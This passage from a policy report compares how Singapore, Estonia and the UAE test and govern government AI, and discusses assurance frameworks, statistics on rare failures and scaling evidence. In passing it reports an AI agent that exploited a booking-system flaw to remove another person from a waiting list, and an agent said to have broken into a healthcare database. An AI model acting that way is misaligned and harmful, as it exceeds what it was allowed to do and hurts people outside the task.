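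7. Monitor it after release. The hospital could track how often doctors overrule the application, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

The extra checks in the third step help locate a fault. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the engineers know the application misapplied the guidelines. Ordinary software can also do these checks, so the hospital depends less on a second AI model to judge the first.

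A hospital in another country could copy all seven steps, but it would need its own records, perhaps in another language, and its doctors might follow different guidelines. It might also choose a different threshold. Doctors may accept a tool that makes more mistakes if their patients wait months for a specialist, since the alternative is no advice.

### From AI Verify to the testing of agents

In 2022, Singapore introduced AI Verify, a testing framework that any organisation may use. Its software runs technical tests on a model, such as comparing error rates for men and women. The framework also includes process checks, which require evidence that staff have managed the risks, such as a record of who can overrule the model. AI Verify does not set ethical standards of its own, so a completed report shows what an organisation checked, not that its system is safe. A separate toolkit, Project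 Moonshot, covers large language models.

In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which shifted Singapore's focus from testing AI models to testing the applications built on them. The pilot paired 17 organisations that used or planned to use generative AI with 16 specialist testers. About half of these 33 organisations were based in Singapore. Most were companies, but a few were public bodies, including the health agency Synapxe, whose chatbot one tester checked for harmful content.

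The main practical problem was test data, which 13 of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating. Standard test sets were useful mainly for catching offensive or dangerous content, because they contain no questions about a particular hospital's reports or a particular bank's rules. Most testers used a few hundred cases, and many exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. A small government could manage that, but a few hundred cases will miss rare errors. Even if an application passes 300 tests without a mistake, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

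In a guest article in the pilot report, the co-founder of one testing company mistakenly writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases. The correct number is about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would catch the failure only 63% of the time. A ministry that copied the figure into its own rules would run far too few tests and place too much confidence in the results.

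IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how organisations test AI, so they decided not to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but the pilot therefore cannot show how many applications failed or whether their owners fixed them. Another government would particularly want to know this before copying the approach.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, released in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what an agent can do and how much it may decide alone. For example, an agency could let a childcare subsidy agent read income records but not change them, and require an official's approval before the agent rejects a family's application. The framework warns that people tend to trust a system that has worked well before, so it recommends regular audits of the human checks too.

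The framework is for any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. According to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026), Teo admitted at the launch that the framework was less complete than the government wanted, but thought it better to state some expectations than none.

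The framework left much of the testing detail to later guidance. That same month, IMDA released its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, for chatbots and other applications built on language models. It includes advice on how much testing is enough and which scores are good enough. A second kit, for agents, followed on 14 October. Its four steps are to identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

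The agent kit covers how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class, but found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that only measured whether the agent had improved its user's chance of a place might have counted this as a success, but the problem would be visible in the log of the agent's actions.

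Like the earlier guidance, the kit is voluntary and aimed at organisations in general. Chee reported that IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some of these companies also sell agents, so they had an interest in the tests, as Google did in the sandbox.

At the same event, Ng named the first five testing firms accredited by the AI Verify Foundation, all of which had been testers in the 2025 pilot. The foundation assesses each firm's technical skill, track record and finances, and accredits it for one year and only for particular kinds of test. This should help a ministry avoid an incompetent tester.

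Participants in the pilot asked that two firms testing the same system reach the same verdict, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, but accreditation does not guarantee this. The foundation could check whether verdicts match by giving several accredited firms the same application without telling them one another's results.

### Which rules bind a government?

No public rule appears to require Singapore's government systems to pass any of these tests. Agencies can use GovTech's testing and screening products, Litmus and Sentinel. The government may have stricter internal rules, but outsiders cannot see them and so cannot check whether agencies follow them.

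| Instrument | Whom it covers | Is it binding? | Must government systems pass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Any organisation that chooses to use it | No | No public requirement |
| Global AI Assurance Pilot | 17 deployers and 16 testers | No | No, though some public bodies took part |
| Agentic AI framework | Organisations deploying agents in Singapore | No, but existing laws apply | No public requirement |
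| Agent testing kit | Organisations deploying agents | No | No public requirement |
| EU AI Act in Estonia | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the system is high-risk |
| UAE principles and labels | Companies and public bodies, depending on the scheme | Mostly not | No general test |

In Estonia, the EU's AI Act will impose duties on both the supplier of a high-risk system and the agency that uses it. The supplier has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. It must also show that the system is accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The agency has to appoint competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and assess its effect on people's rights before using it. An agency that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

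These duties start in December 2027 for benefits decisions and other sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An Estonian hospital with an application like Changi's would probably face the later date if the application counts as a medical device.

Even binding duties do not always require independent testing. Under the Act, suppliers of most systems for sensitive uses assess their own compliance, and each member state decides how far it can fine public bodies. Few Estonian agencies with their own AI used independent testing when the auditors surveyed them. The Act should still change what agencies do, because those with a high-risk system will at least have to keep evidence that a court or regulator can examine.

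The UAE's 2024 national charter has 12 principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight. Dubai has offered ethical guidelines and a self-assessment tool since 2019. An agency can use these to consider its risks, but none of them specifies what error rate is too high.

Dubai has also introduced two labels. Its AI Seal certifies companies, and the emirate has said that its government bodies will buy AI services only from companies that hold it, which gives the seal some force. But Dubai ranks the companies partly by their contribution to the economy, so a high rank is weak evidence that a particular product works. The other is a set of icons that show how much of a publication people and machines each produced, but not whether it is accurate.

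### How far have Singapore's frameworks spread?

Singapore has tried to make AI Verify easier to adopt by mapping it to documents that companies elsewhere already use. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* includes mappings to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Each mapping shows which parts of the two documents correspond. If both cover who is responsible for a system, for example, a company can use the same evidence for both.

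Mapping one framework to another saves paperwork but provides limited assurance. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an organisation manages AI, so a well-run organisation could meet the standard and still have a chatbot that gives wrong answers. The NIST framework is voluntary, and a mapping to either document does not establish that a system complies with the EU's AI Act. A company that used AI Verify in Singapore would still have to meet the Act's requirements before supplying a benefits system to Estonia.

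Foreign companies have shown some interest. The deployers and testers in the 2025 pilot came from places including Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. In June 2026 Singapore and Microsoft agreed to test the most advanced AI models together and to exchange governance frameworks (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). But agreeing to exchange frameworks does not commit Microsoft to passing Singapore's tests.

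There is less evidence that larger countries have adopted the frameworks for their own governments. Australia, for instance, drafted its own assurance framework and tried it in 21 agencies in late 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) published a report on the trial and planned to use the findings to revise the framework. The report gives other governments a published account of how a framework worked inside public agencies, which Singapore's pilot does not.

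Governments have cooperated more on testing methods. The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same model together in 2024, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that small differences in method could change the results considerably. If specialists find it hard to get matching results, two ministries using the same written framework may get very different ones. A later exercise on agents, which included Australia, Kenya, South Korea and Britain, was mainly meant to improve the tests, not to rank the models, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*.

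Singapore's approach is most likely to spread between governments through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ASEAN's voluntary 2024 guide to AI governance draws heavily on an earlier Singaporean framework. Singapore also leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). AsiaOne reported that Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, when it plans to promote international standards and common tools for testing AI agents. However, ASEAN works by consensus, so Singapore cannot require Indonesia or Vietnam to use the tools.

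Common tools would also need local content. Fourtitude, a company in the 2025 pilot, supplies a customer service chatbot to public bodies and utilities in Malaysia. It worried that the chatbot might offend religious, racial or cultural sensitivities, so its tester wrote hostile prompts specific to Malaysia. A test written for Singapore might have missed such offence, although the two countries are neighbours and share several languages.

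Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) argues more broadly that advanced economies have developed AI assurance mainly for themselves, so the methods reflect their own ideas of risk. Singapore is also a rich country, and poorer members of ASEAN may lack the data and specialists its tests require. They could share the software and the general method, and spend their limited money on local test cases.

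Adoption by every ASEAN government would not show that the tools reduce harm. A better test would measure their effects on people. If several ministries introduced the same kind of benefits chatbot, half could use the framework before launch while the others followed their usual procedure. Researchers could then compare how often each group's chatbots gave wrong advice and how quickly staff corrected it. No such study of AI Verify, the agentic framework or the testing kits appears to be public, so a government that borrows them is relying on their sensible design rather than a record of results.

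### Voluntary tests or enforceable rules?

A ministry can adopt a voluntary framework without waiting for parliament, and its publisher can revise it quickly. IMDA published its agentic framework in January 2026, added case studies in May and released the testing kit in October. That year, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. *Singapore's AI Ecosystem* (Verstappen, 2025), a report for the Dutch government's enterprise agency, contrasts Singapore's sector-specific "soft law" with the EU's hard law, which sorts uses by risk.

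Guidelines can also inform later laws. In a written reply to Parliament in July, MDDI (2026) said that sector-specific guidelines may give regulators useful feedback before they decide on future policy. This is sensible when nobody yet knows which rules will work. For instance, a regulator might learn that officials approve almost everything an AI agent proposes, and decide not to rely on their approval as the main safeguard.

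But the organisations most likely to cause harm may be the least likely to take voluntary tests. In May, Sylvia Lim, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked what would lead the government to turn the agentic framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI replied that it would keep monitoring how sectors used agents and adjust the framework as necessary, but did not say what would prompt that change. When another member asked about compulsory requirements in August, MDDI referred him to its July reply, which had said that regulation would depend on the use, the likely harm and whether existing measures worked.

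The ministry's main answer is that existing laws already cover many of the risks, and in October 2025 it cited those on personal data, fair employment and broadcasting (MDDI, 2025). An employer cannot escape a discrimination claim by blaming its software, so a company has a legal reason to test. The argument is weaker for government AI, because Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act does not apply to public agencies, which follow separate rules on data. A law that forbids unfair results also does not, by itself, require anyone to check for them before launch.

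The government's tone changed in autumn 2026. Teo raised the idea of AI safety regulation in September, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). On 2 October she said that AI companies' existing safeguards, including tests before release, were insufficient because malicious users can turn to openly available models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). Better assurance in government would not solve that problem, since a criminal with an open model has no reason to follow a ministry's framework.

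Soon afterwards, members of parliament asked how well Singapore could withstand attacks by autonomous agents, after an OpenAI agent broke into a national healthcare database in Australia. Teo replied on 6 October that no Singaporean agency had received a report of such an attack. She also said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

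The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that existing rules applied to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. He said regulators were working with operators of critical services on safeguards, "whether voluntary or not", as Elysia Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*. Singapore may therefore be moving towards binding rules for some uses, but neither minister announced a law or a date.

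Another government need not wait for Singapore to decide whether to make its voluntary tests compulsory. It could require them for its own agencies through purchasing contracts. A ministry buying an AI agent for benefits could require an outside tester, thresholds set in advance by its own staff, and publication of the results. Judging by the 2025 pilot, a basic test might add a few weeks to the project. Publication would probably meet more resistance than the delay, because neither the supplier nor the minister would want the public to see a poor score.

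## When does small scale make the results misleading?

A ministry in a large country could run every test that Singapore recommends and still not know how far a result from 6 million people applies to its own residents (its external validity). Small scale is most misleading about rare failures, which may never occur in a small country, and about coordination, because a large country has many more agencies to connect. It is less misleading about ordinary errors, and it can make software look more expensive than it would be elsewhere. Research on expanded programmes also suggests that early results can mislead because the first places and teams to run trials are unusual, a problem that has little to do with population.

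### Failures too rare to show up

Suppose Estonia lets an AI agent make one decision about each of its 1.4 million residents, and nobody finds a serious failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each decision independently has the same probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For 1.4 million decisions, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 2.1 per million.

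If the failure rate were at its upper limit of about 2.1 per million decisions, a country of 340 million, roughly the size of the United States, would see about 730 failures at one decision per resident. The real number might be zero, but Estonia's clean record could not rule out several hundred families in the larger country losing a benefit by mistake. If the true rate were one per million, Estonia would have about a one in four chance of seeing no failures, while the larger country should expect about 340.

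A small country can partly make up for its size by collecting data for longer. Ten years of data, at one decision per resident per year, would lower the limit to about 0.2 per million, or 73 failures in the larger country. However, this works only if the system stays the same, and suppliers replace their language models far more often than once a decade.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because software tends to fail repeatedly on the same kind of case. The losses from India's Aadhaar checks, for instance, fell on people who had not linked their Aadhaar number to their ration card. Estonia will probably notice if an agent misreads the income of everyone with two employers, since it has plenty of such people. But it has no provincial taxes, so no number of Estonian cases would reveal that the agent misreads a provincial tax credit.

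The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If staff and residents notice only half of them, the upper limit doubles to about 4.3 per million.

### Errors that grow with the population

Common errors are easier than rare ones to learn about from a small country. Suppose an agent makes one decision per resident and gets 1% of them wrong. That means 14,000 mistakes in Estonia and 3.4 million in the country of 340 million, but the larger country also has more officials to correct them. If both countries employ one caseworker for every 10,000 residents, Estonia has 140 and the larger country has 34,000. Each caseworker then has 100 mistakes to correct in either country, and each resident faces the same risk.

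This holds only if staffing grows with the population. A government that buys the agent to save money may halve the number of caseworkers, which would leave each remaining caseworker with 200 mistakes.

Some ways of correcting mistakes are also hard to scale up. In a small administration, a caseworker may fix a wrong income record by phoning someone she knows at the tax board. Officials could handle a good share of 14,000 mistakes this way, but 3.4 million would need a formal procedure and staff to run it. A trial in Estonia could therefore give a fair idea of the error rate but make the errors look easier to correct than they would be in a larger country.

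### Many more agencies to connect

The number of possible links between agencies grows much faster than the number of agencies. With *n* bodies there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a hundred times as many bodies have about ten thousand times as many pairs. Few bodies need data from all the others, and a shared exchange layer such as X-Road lets each body connect once instead of building a separate link to every partner. The figures below are illustrations:

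| | 50 bodies | 5,000 bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Possible links between pairs | 1,225 | About 12.5 million |
| Connections to a shared exchange layer | 50 | 5,000 |
| Permissions to agree, if each body needs data from ten others | 500 | 50,000 |

With an exchange layer, the technical work grows roughly in proportion to the number of government bodies, so most of the large country's disadvantage disappears. The work of setting permissions remains, because each pair of bodies still has to agree on what to share and why.

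Federal law can make those agreements harder. Suppose a federation leaves childcare subsidies to its regions, and one region counts a grandmother's pension as household income while its neighbour does not. The exchange layer can deliver the family's income data within a second, but an agent designed for the first region would wrongly count the pension in the neighbouring one. The national government may have no power to make the regions use the same definition or even join the exchange.

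Old systems also take longer to connect to an AI agent. A benefits database that exports one file each night cannot answer a live query until somebody builds an adapter for it. Estonia avoided much of this work by introducing its data-exchange system, X-Road, early. If a small state connects three agencies to an AI agent in a month, a federation with forty-year-old databases cannot infer much from that about how long its own project would take.

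### Fixed costs favour large countries

A large country can also spread the cost of a system over more people. The €6 million spent on Bürokratt comes to about €4.30 per Estonian, but the same sum would be only 7 cents per German. A German version would cost more than that, since it would need more integration and be more expensive to run. But an assistant that is poor value in Estonia could still be good value in Germany, so a disappointing result in a small state may understate how worthwhile the system would be in a larger one.

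A large country gets this advantage only if it builds a system once. If each of Germany's 16 states spent €6 million on its own chatbot, the cost would rise to about €1.15 per resident, and the country would have 16 chatbots to maintain.

In France, a review by three government inspectorates found that ministries were separately developing tools for the same general tasks, such as summarising and translating (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026, *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*). The state's digital directorate, DINUM, had identified more than 140 AI products, and the number of projects per ministry ranged from 0 to 74.

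The amounts were small for a country of France's size. Between 2023 and 2025, DINUM committed €8.7 million to AI, ministries €26.2 million and the employment agency €18.7 million, a total of about 78 cents per resident. Estonia planned to spend €12 million directly on creating AI systems over three years, roughly eleven times as much per person. The comparison is rough because the French total leaves out local government and many other bodies.

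Fixed costs matter inside a country too. Cunéo and colleagues report that 90% of French cities were involved in AI, while 73% of municipalities with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants had no AI projects. A village, like a small state, has few people to share the fixed costs, but it can use a tool that the national government has already paid for.

### Who goes first?

Some of the best evidence on early adopters comes from American electricity companies. The firm Opower sends households letters that compare their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar homes and suggest ways to save. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, analysed 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households. The households that received letters at each site were chosen at random, so the comparison within a site was sound.

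Households at the first ten sites cut their electricity use by about 1.7%. At the next 101 sites, the average cut was 1.26%. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the later results, adjusting for differences such as house size and electric heating, but the predictions were still 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high. In a national programme, an error of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

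Site selection bias arises when the places that try a programme differ from the rest in ways that affect the result. Richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt Opower's energy-saving letters, and people there responded more strongly. Many utilities also began with customers who used a lot of electricity and so had more to cut. For-profit utilities, whose customers responded less, tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked. Opower does not seem to have deliberately sought out the most responsive utilities, since neither side knew beforehand where the letters would work best.

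Allcott also gives an example from surgery. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation for hardened neck arteries, and admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience and low death rates. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. A later study found that patients died significantly more often at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been the better choice for some patients at those hospitals.

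Estonia, Singapore and the UAE resemble the early utilities and the selected hospitals. A government whose residents already log in to public services online is more likely to try an AI agent, and those residents are more likely to manage it without help. Its staff are also better placed to notice when the agent goes wrong. Ten randomised trials were not enough to predict the effect of a simple letter elsewhere in the same country, and these three small states do not appear to have published any randomised trials of their government AI.

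A small state's results could also understate the benefits elsewhere. Allcott points out that organisations willing to try new programmes may already run many good ones, which leaves less to improve. Estonian registers can already supply much of the data for a form, so an AI agent might save a parent only two minutes there. It might save her half an hour in a country where she has to find and copy every document, if it read the documents correctly. An outsider therefore cannot correct for selection by reducing a small state's results by a fixed percentage.

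### When somebody else runs the programme

Results can also change when a different organisation takes over a programme. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of hiring extra primary teachers on short contracts. The researchers randomly divided 192 state schools into three groups of 64. The first group received no extra teacher, the second received one through World Vision, an international charity, and the third received one on an identical contract through the Kenyan government.

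By the end of the trial, test scores in the charity's schools were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in the schools with no extra teacher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. In the government's schools, the gain was 0.02 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The contrast depends on adjusting for scores before the trial, which happened to be somewhat higher in the government's schools. Without the adjustment, the gains were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.12. Bold and colleagues give good reasons for adjusting, and their main result passed several further checks, but it is less secure than it looks from the headline figures.

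Both programmes covered 64 schools, so the number of schools cannot explain the difference between them. National scale may still have affected the results through politics. Four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Teachers in the government's part of the trial may have concluded that their jobs no longer depended on their performance. They also waited longer for their pay and received fewer monitoring visits. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* presents political resistance and weak bureaucratic capacity as the causes, but the researchers describe this part of their findings as more tentative.

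In the trial, scores rose by 0.4 standard deviations where teachers received higher pay and school committees were trained to oversee them, although few schools had this combination. The government did not adopt the features that worked best in its national programme.

The parallel with AI is inexact because governments already run the tools in all three small states. The closer comparison is between a specialised central team, such as Singapore's GovTech, and an ordinary office. A larger country that buys similar software but hands it to a ministry with no engineers is running a different programme, even if the software is the same. Expanding a programme could also provoke the kind of opposition that Kenya saw, since a union that tolerates an AI agent in one office may fight a plan to put one in every office.

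### Why effects shrink

Effects found in small studies often shrink substantially at the scale that interests policymakers, according to *What Can We Learn from Experiments?* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2017). This is known as the "voltage effect". *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) traces the problem to statistical mistakes, unrepresentative people and changed circumstances.

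The statistical problem gets worse when many teams run trials and outsiders notice only the best result. Suppose 20 governments try a tool that saves exactly ten minutes per case everywhere, but each measures the saving with a typical error of three minutes. On average, the largest of the 20 measured savings will be nearly 16 minutes. Delegations that visit only the government with that result will expect far too much, even though nobody has cheated. Singapore and the UAE publish few details of how they measure savings, so visitors have little chance of spotting the overestimate.

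People in a trial may also differ from those a programme reaches later. Earlier studies found that fortified salt reduced anaemia, but a later one found no effect. One explanation is that the earlier studies had sought out adolescent women, who may have benefited more than the general population. Results from AI trials with volunteers may likewise not hold for the general population.

Conditions also change as a programme grows, and staffing is often the main difficulty. When California reduced class sizes across the state, it had to hire many teachers without experience or full certification, which cancelled part of the benefit. A large country that wanted AI engineers in thousands of agencies would face similar competition for skilled people, and would have to pay more, accept less experienced staff or share its best teams between agencies.

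Scaling up can also lower unit costs. A programme to improve behaviour in American schools became cheaper per school as states trained their own coaches. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues therefore compare benefits with costs, instead of looking only at whether the benefits shrink. A large country might save less time per case than Singapore and still get better value, because it spreads the development cost over far more cases.

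The 2019 paper sets out a theoretical model with examples, so it does not show how often each problem occurs. *A Simple Rational Expectations Model of the Voltage Effect* adds another key cause, which is that the people who ran a trial usually know more about its weaknesses than the people deciding whether to expand it. One remedy in the 2019 paper is to measure the effects again at full scale, preferably with another experiment.

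### Are cities and regions closer comparisons?

A sceptic could argue that large countries do not need foreign testbeds, because they can use their own cities, regions and agencies. French towns share laws, a language, unions and national databases. If a chatbot works in one of them, the others have much better reason to expect the same result than if it had worked in Singapore. In Plaisir, a town near Paris, Cunéo and colleagues report that the municipality missed 8% of calls after introducing a conversational AI agent, compared with 55% before. That result is directly useful to other French towns, though a drop in missed calls does not show that callers got correct answers.

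But domestic pilots can have the same selection problem. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied 633 policies that China's central government had tried in selected places since 1980. More than 80% of the experiments were in areas better off than average. Nearly half of this imbalance came from politicians' incentives, such as local leaders' hopes of promotion.

Local governments also tried harder during a trial. They spent almost 5% more on the policy area concerned, and this extra spending did not continue when the policy spread to the rest of the country. The central government did not fully allow for either problem. If a trial area received a windfall from land sales, for example, its policy was more likely to become national. Once a policy became national, places that resembled the trial areas benefited most.

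China's system of political promotion is unusual, so other countries may have less of this bias. Wang and Yang cite research that found only limited selection of this kind among the American states that lead policy innovation. But the warning seems relevant to the UAE, where the prime minister will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI standards. A minister who expects to be judged on a pilot has a strong reason to give it the best staff.

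A large country can choose test sites by lottery at home, which it cannot do abroad, to reduce selection bias. To test an agent for childcare subsidies, for example, it could group its municipalities by size and income, randomly draw a few from each group, and give them only the money and staff that every municipality would have later. In Allcott's data, even a fairly small random sample of sites predicted the overall effect better than the self-selected sites that went first. When the predictions were based on self-selected sites, much of the error remained until nearly all 111 sites had joined.

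Persuading the chosen places to take part may be difficult. When American researchers approached 200 job training centres for an evaluation in the 1980s, only 16 agreed. A federal government may have no power to insist, and the places that refuse will probably have the oldest systems and fewest staff.

A mayor can buy a chatbot but cannot issue a national digital identity or change the law on electronic signatures. A small state can test those changes more fully because it controls the whole system. But a large country's government would probably learn more about workload, local rules or the state of old databases from a few randomly chosen towns than from Estonia.

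### What happened to Albert?

France's assistant Albert is a useful test of whether large countries struggle with AI because of their size. An engineer at DINUM wrote its first code in June 2023 and developed it with eight colleagues. The prime minister announced in a speech that this "sovereign" French AI would revolutionise public services. DINUM planned to introduce Albert in the following months to volunteer advisers at France Services centres, where residents get help with paperwork from several agencies.

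GovInsider reported that the Albert pilot was unreliable, and the government did not then extend the tool in its original form. The size of France's population probably did not cause the pilot's problems, because the number of pensioners does not affect whether an answer about a pension is correct, and a pilot with volunteers did not have to handle national demand. The breadth of the task may have mattered more, because advisers at the centres need answers about many agencies' rules. Estonia had similar difficulty expanding Bürokratt beyond single agencies.

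Other French tools have done better in the same large country. Services Publics+, a website where people can comment on their dealings with public services, uses AI to help officials draft replies. Early official figures from DINUM put the average response time at three days, down from seven, and 74% of users said they were satisfied. Cunéo and colleagues also report a new average of three days, but down from 19. The average therefore fell by either 57% or 84%, depending on the starting point. The early figures also came from services that had volunteered, so they may overstate the tool's benefits.

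Size may have made things harder indirectly. A large state has more ministries that can afford to build their own tools, and Cunéo and colleagues blame weak central coordination for much of the duplication. But France could choose to share more, and it has begun to. Part of the project has survived as infrastructure: a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale describes Albert API, an interface that gives public bodies access to generative AI through a common service. The twelve-country audit found Estonia at a level fairly similar to the others, which suggests that a small population is no great advantage by itself.

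The pilot succeeded in one respect, since France found the problem before extending the tool nationally. The prime minister was wrong to promise a revolution before the results were in, a mistake that leaders of small countries also make.

France then gave another general assistant a more systematic trial. DINUM issued 10,000 licences for it between December 2025 and June 2026, and DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) describes a pilot evaluation of how officials used the tool, what they thought of it and what effects it had. France has more than 5 million public officials, so the licences covered about 0.2% of them. That is plenty for finding common faults, but whether the findings apply to other officials depends mostly on how France chose the 10,000. An enthusiast in a Paris ministry may use the assistant differently from a clerk in a small town hall.

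## Do political conditions matter more than size?

Political conditions probably matter more than size in determining whether faults come to light and whether anyone can make the government correct them, both of which outsiders need from a testbed. Estonia and Singapore have both had to correct government data systems in public. More people can force a correction in Estonia, although one of its systems escaped serious scrutiny for over a decade. Singapore changed its law within a month of its best-known case. The UAE does not appear to have had a comparable public case, perhaps because its systems work well or because few people are able to report when they do not.

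### Who can object?

Suppose an AI agent wrongly refuses childcare subsidies to parents who have two employers. In any of the three countries, a parent can complain and may get her own case corrected. Stopping the agent is harder, because someone has to spot the pattern across cases and have enough power to make the agency respond.

| | Estonia | Singapore | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Can replace the governing coalition | Vote in contested elections, but one party has governed since 1959 | Do not choose the government |
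| Parliament | Can rewrite or reject a government bill | Questions ministers in public; the ruling party won 87 of 97 seats in 2025 | An advisory council that cannot block a law |
| Courts | Can strike down laws and limit agencies' powers | Can overturn unlawful decisions | Can hear claims against agencies; the president appoints the top federal judges |
| Auditors | Published a survey of government AI | Publish yearly findings, including weak IT controls | Answer to the president; no public audit of government AI appears to exist |
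| Data protection authority | Covers public bodies but cannot fine them | Does not cover public agencies | Has no power over government data under the federal law |
| Press | Can expose and criticise state systems | Can criticise, but ministers can order corrections to online articles | Risks prosecution for harming the state's reputation |

Estonia also has a Chancellor of Justice, who can investigate a public body on her own initiative and ask the Supreme Court to overturn a law. Singapore has no such office and no freedom of information act, so outsiders depend heavily on what ministers tell Parliament.

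Estonia, Singapore and the UAE differ widely in international rankings. Reporters Without Borders ranked Estonia 2nd of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025, Singapore 123rd and the UAE 164th. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100, gave Estonia a score in the mid-90s that year, Singapore 48 and the UAE 18. But Transparency International's 2024 corruption index ranked Singapore 3rd least corrupt in the world, Estonia 13th and the UAE 23rd. These rankings rely heavily on expert opinion, so small differences mean little. The large ones suggest that a government can be honest and competent without giving outsiders much power to object.

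### Which data laws bind the government?

If a Singaporean bank leaks its customers' data, the data protection commission can investigate and fine it, and customers who suffer a loss can sue under the Personal Data Protection Act. The act does not apply to ministries and other public agencies, which follow a 2018 act on public sector governance and the government's internal instructions. An officer who misuses data can go to prison, but the government investigates its own agencies. The government argues that the public expects agencies to share data and work as one, and that consent rules written for companies would make this difficult. This is a fair reason for different rules on sharing, but not for preventing an independent regulator from investigating breaches.

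The UAE's 2021 federal data protection law exempts government data and the government bodies that hold it. The law would therefore cover a private company's recruitment software but not an AI agent that processes residence permits for a ministry. Health data has separate rules. In Abu Dhabi, these allow providers to share medical records through a common exchange without the patient's written consent, as Rashid reports, although patients can ask the provider that collected the records to limit sharing.

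In Estonia, EU data protection law covers public bodies as well as companies. People can ask an agency what it holds about them, and the law restricts decisions that software makes alone. The Data Protection Inspectorate can order an agency to change its practice but cannot fine it. The lawyer Kristena Kutti points this out in *Right to respect for family and private life* and argues that public criticism of the state's breaches must therefore be stronger. Estonia's recent disputes support her argument, because they arose in agencies that already had legal duties to protect data.

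### Residents without a vote

Most people who use the UAE's public services are not citizens and cannot vote even for the advisory council. Many have residence permits that depend on their employer, though long-term visas have loosened this tie for some. If an AI agent wrongly rejects a nurse's permit renewal, she can appeal, but she has to argue with the government that decides whether she may stay. She might hesitate even more to criticise the agent online, because a 2021 law makes it a crime to publish content that damages the state's reputation, and she may not know which complaints would break it.

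Foreign residents do have some influence because they can leave. The UAE's economy depends on them, so the government has good reason to renew their permits quickly and answer their questions. But being able to leave protects a surgeon whom several countries want to hire much better than a labourer who borrowed money to come. It also gives the government little reason to fix a fault that affects only a few people.

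The other two countries also have many residents without a full vote. About four in ten people in Singapore are not citizens. Estonia used to let long-term foreign residents vote in local elections, but in 2025 it amended its constitution to take this right from citizens of non-EU countries and, after one more election, from stateless people (*Estonian president promulgates constitutional amendment*, The Baltic Times, 2025). These residents can still complain to the Chancellor of Justice, who helps people regardless of citizenship. For someone wrongly refused a benefit, this may matter more than a vote, because one faulty piece of software rarely decides an election.

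### Singapore's TraceTogether data

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, in March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged Bluetooth signals so that health officials could find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Ministers said officials would use the data only for contact tracing. By January 2021 nearly 80% of residents were using the app or a wearable device that did the same job, partly because many public places were going to require one for entry.

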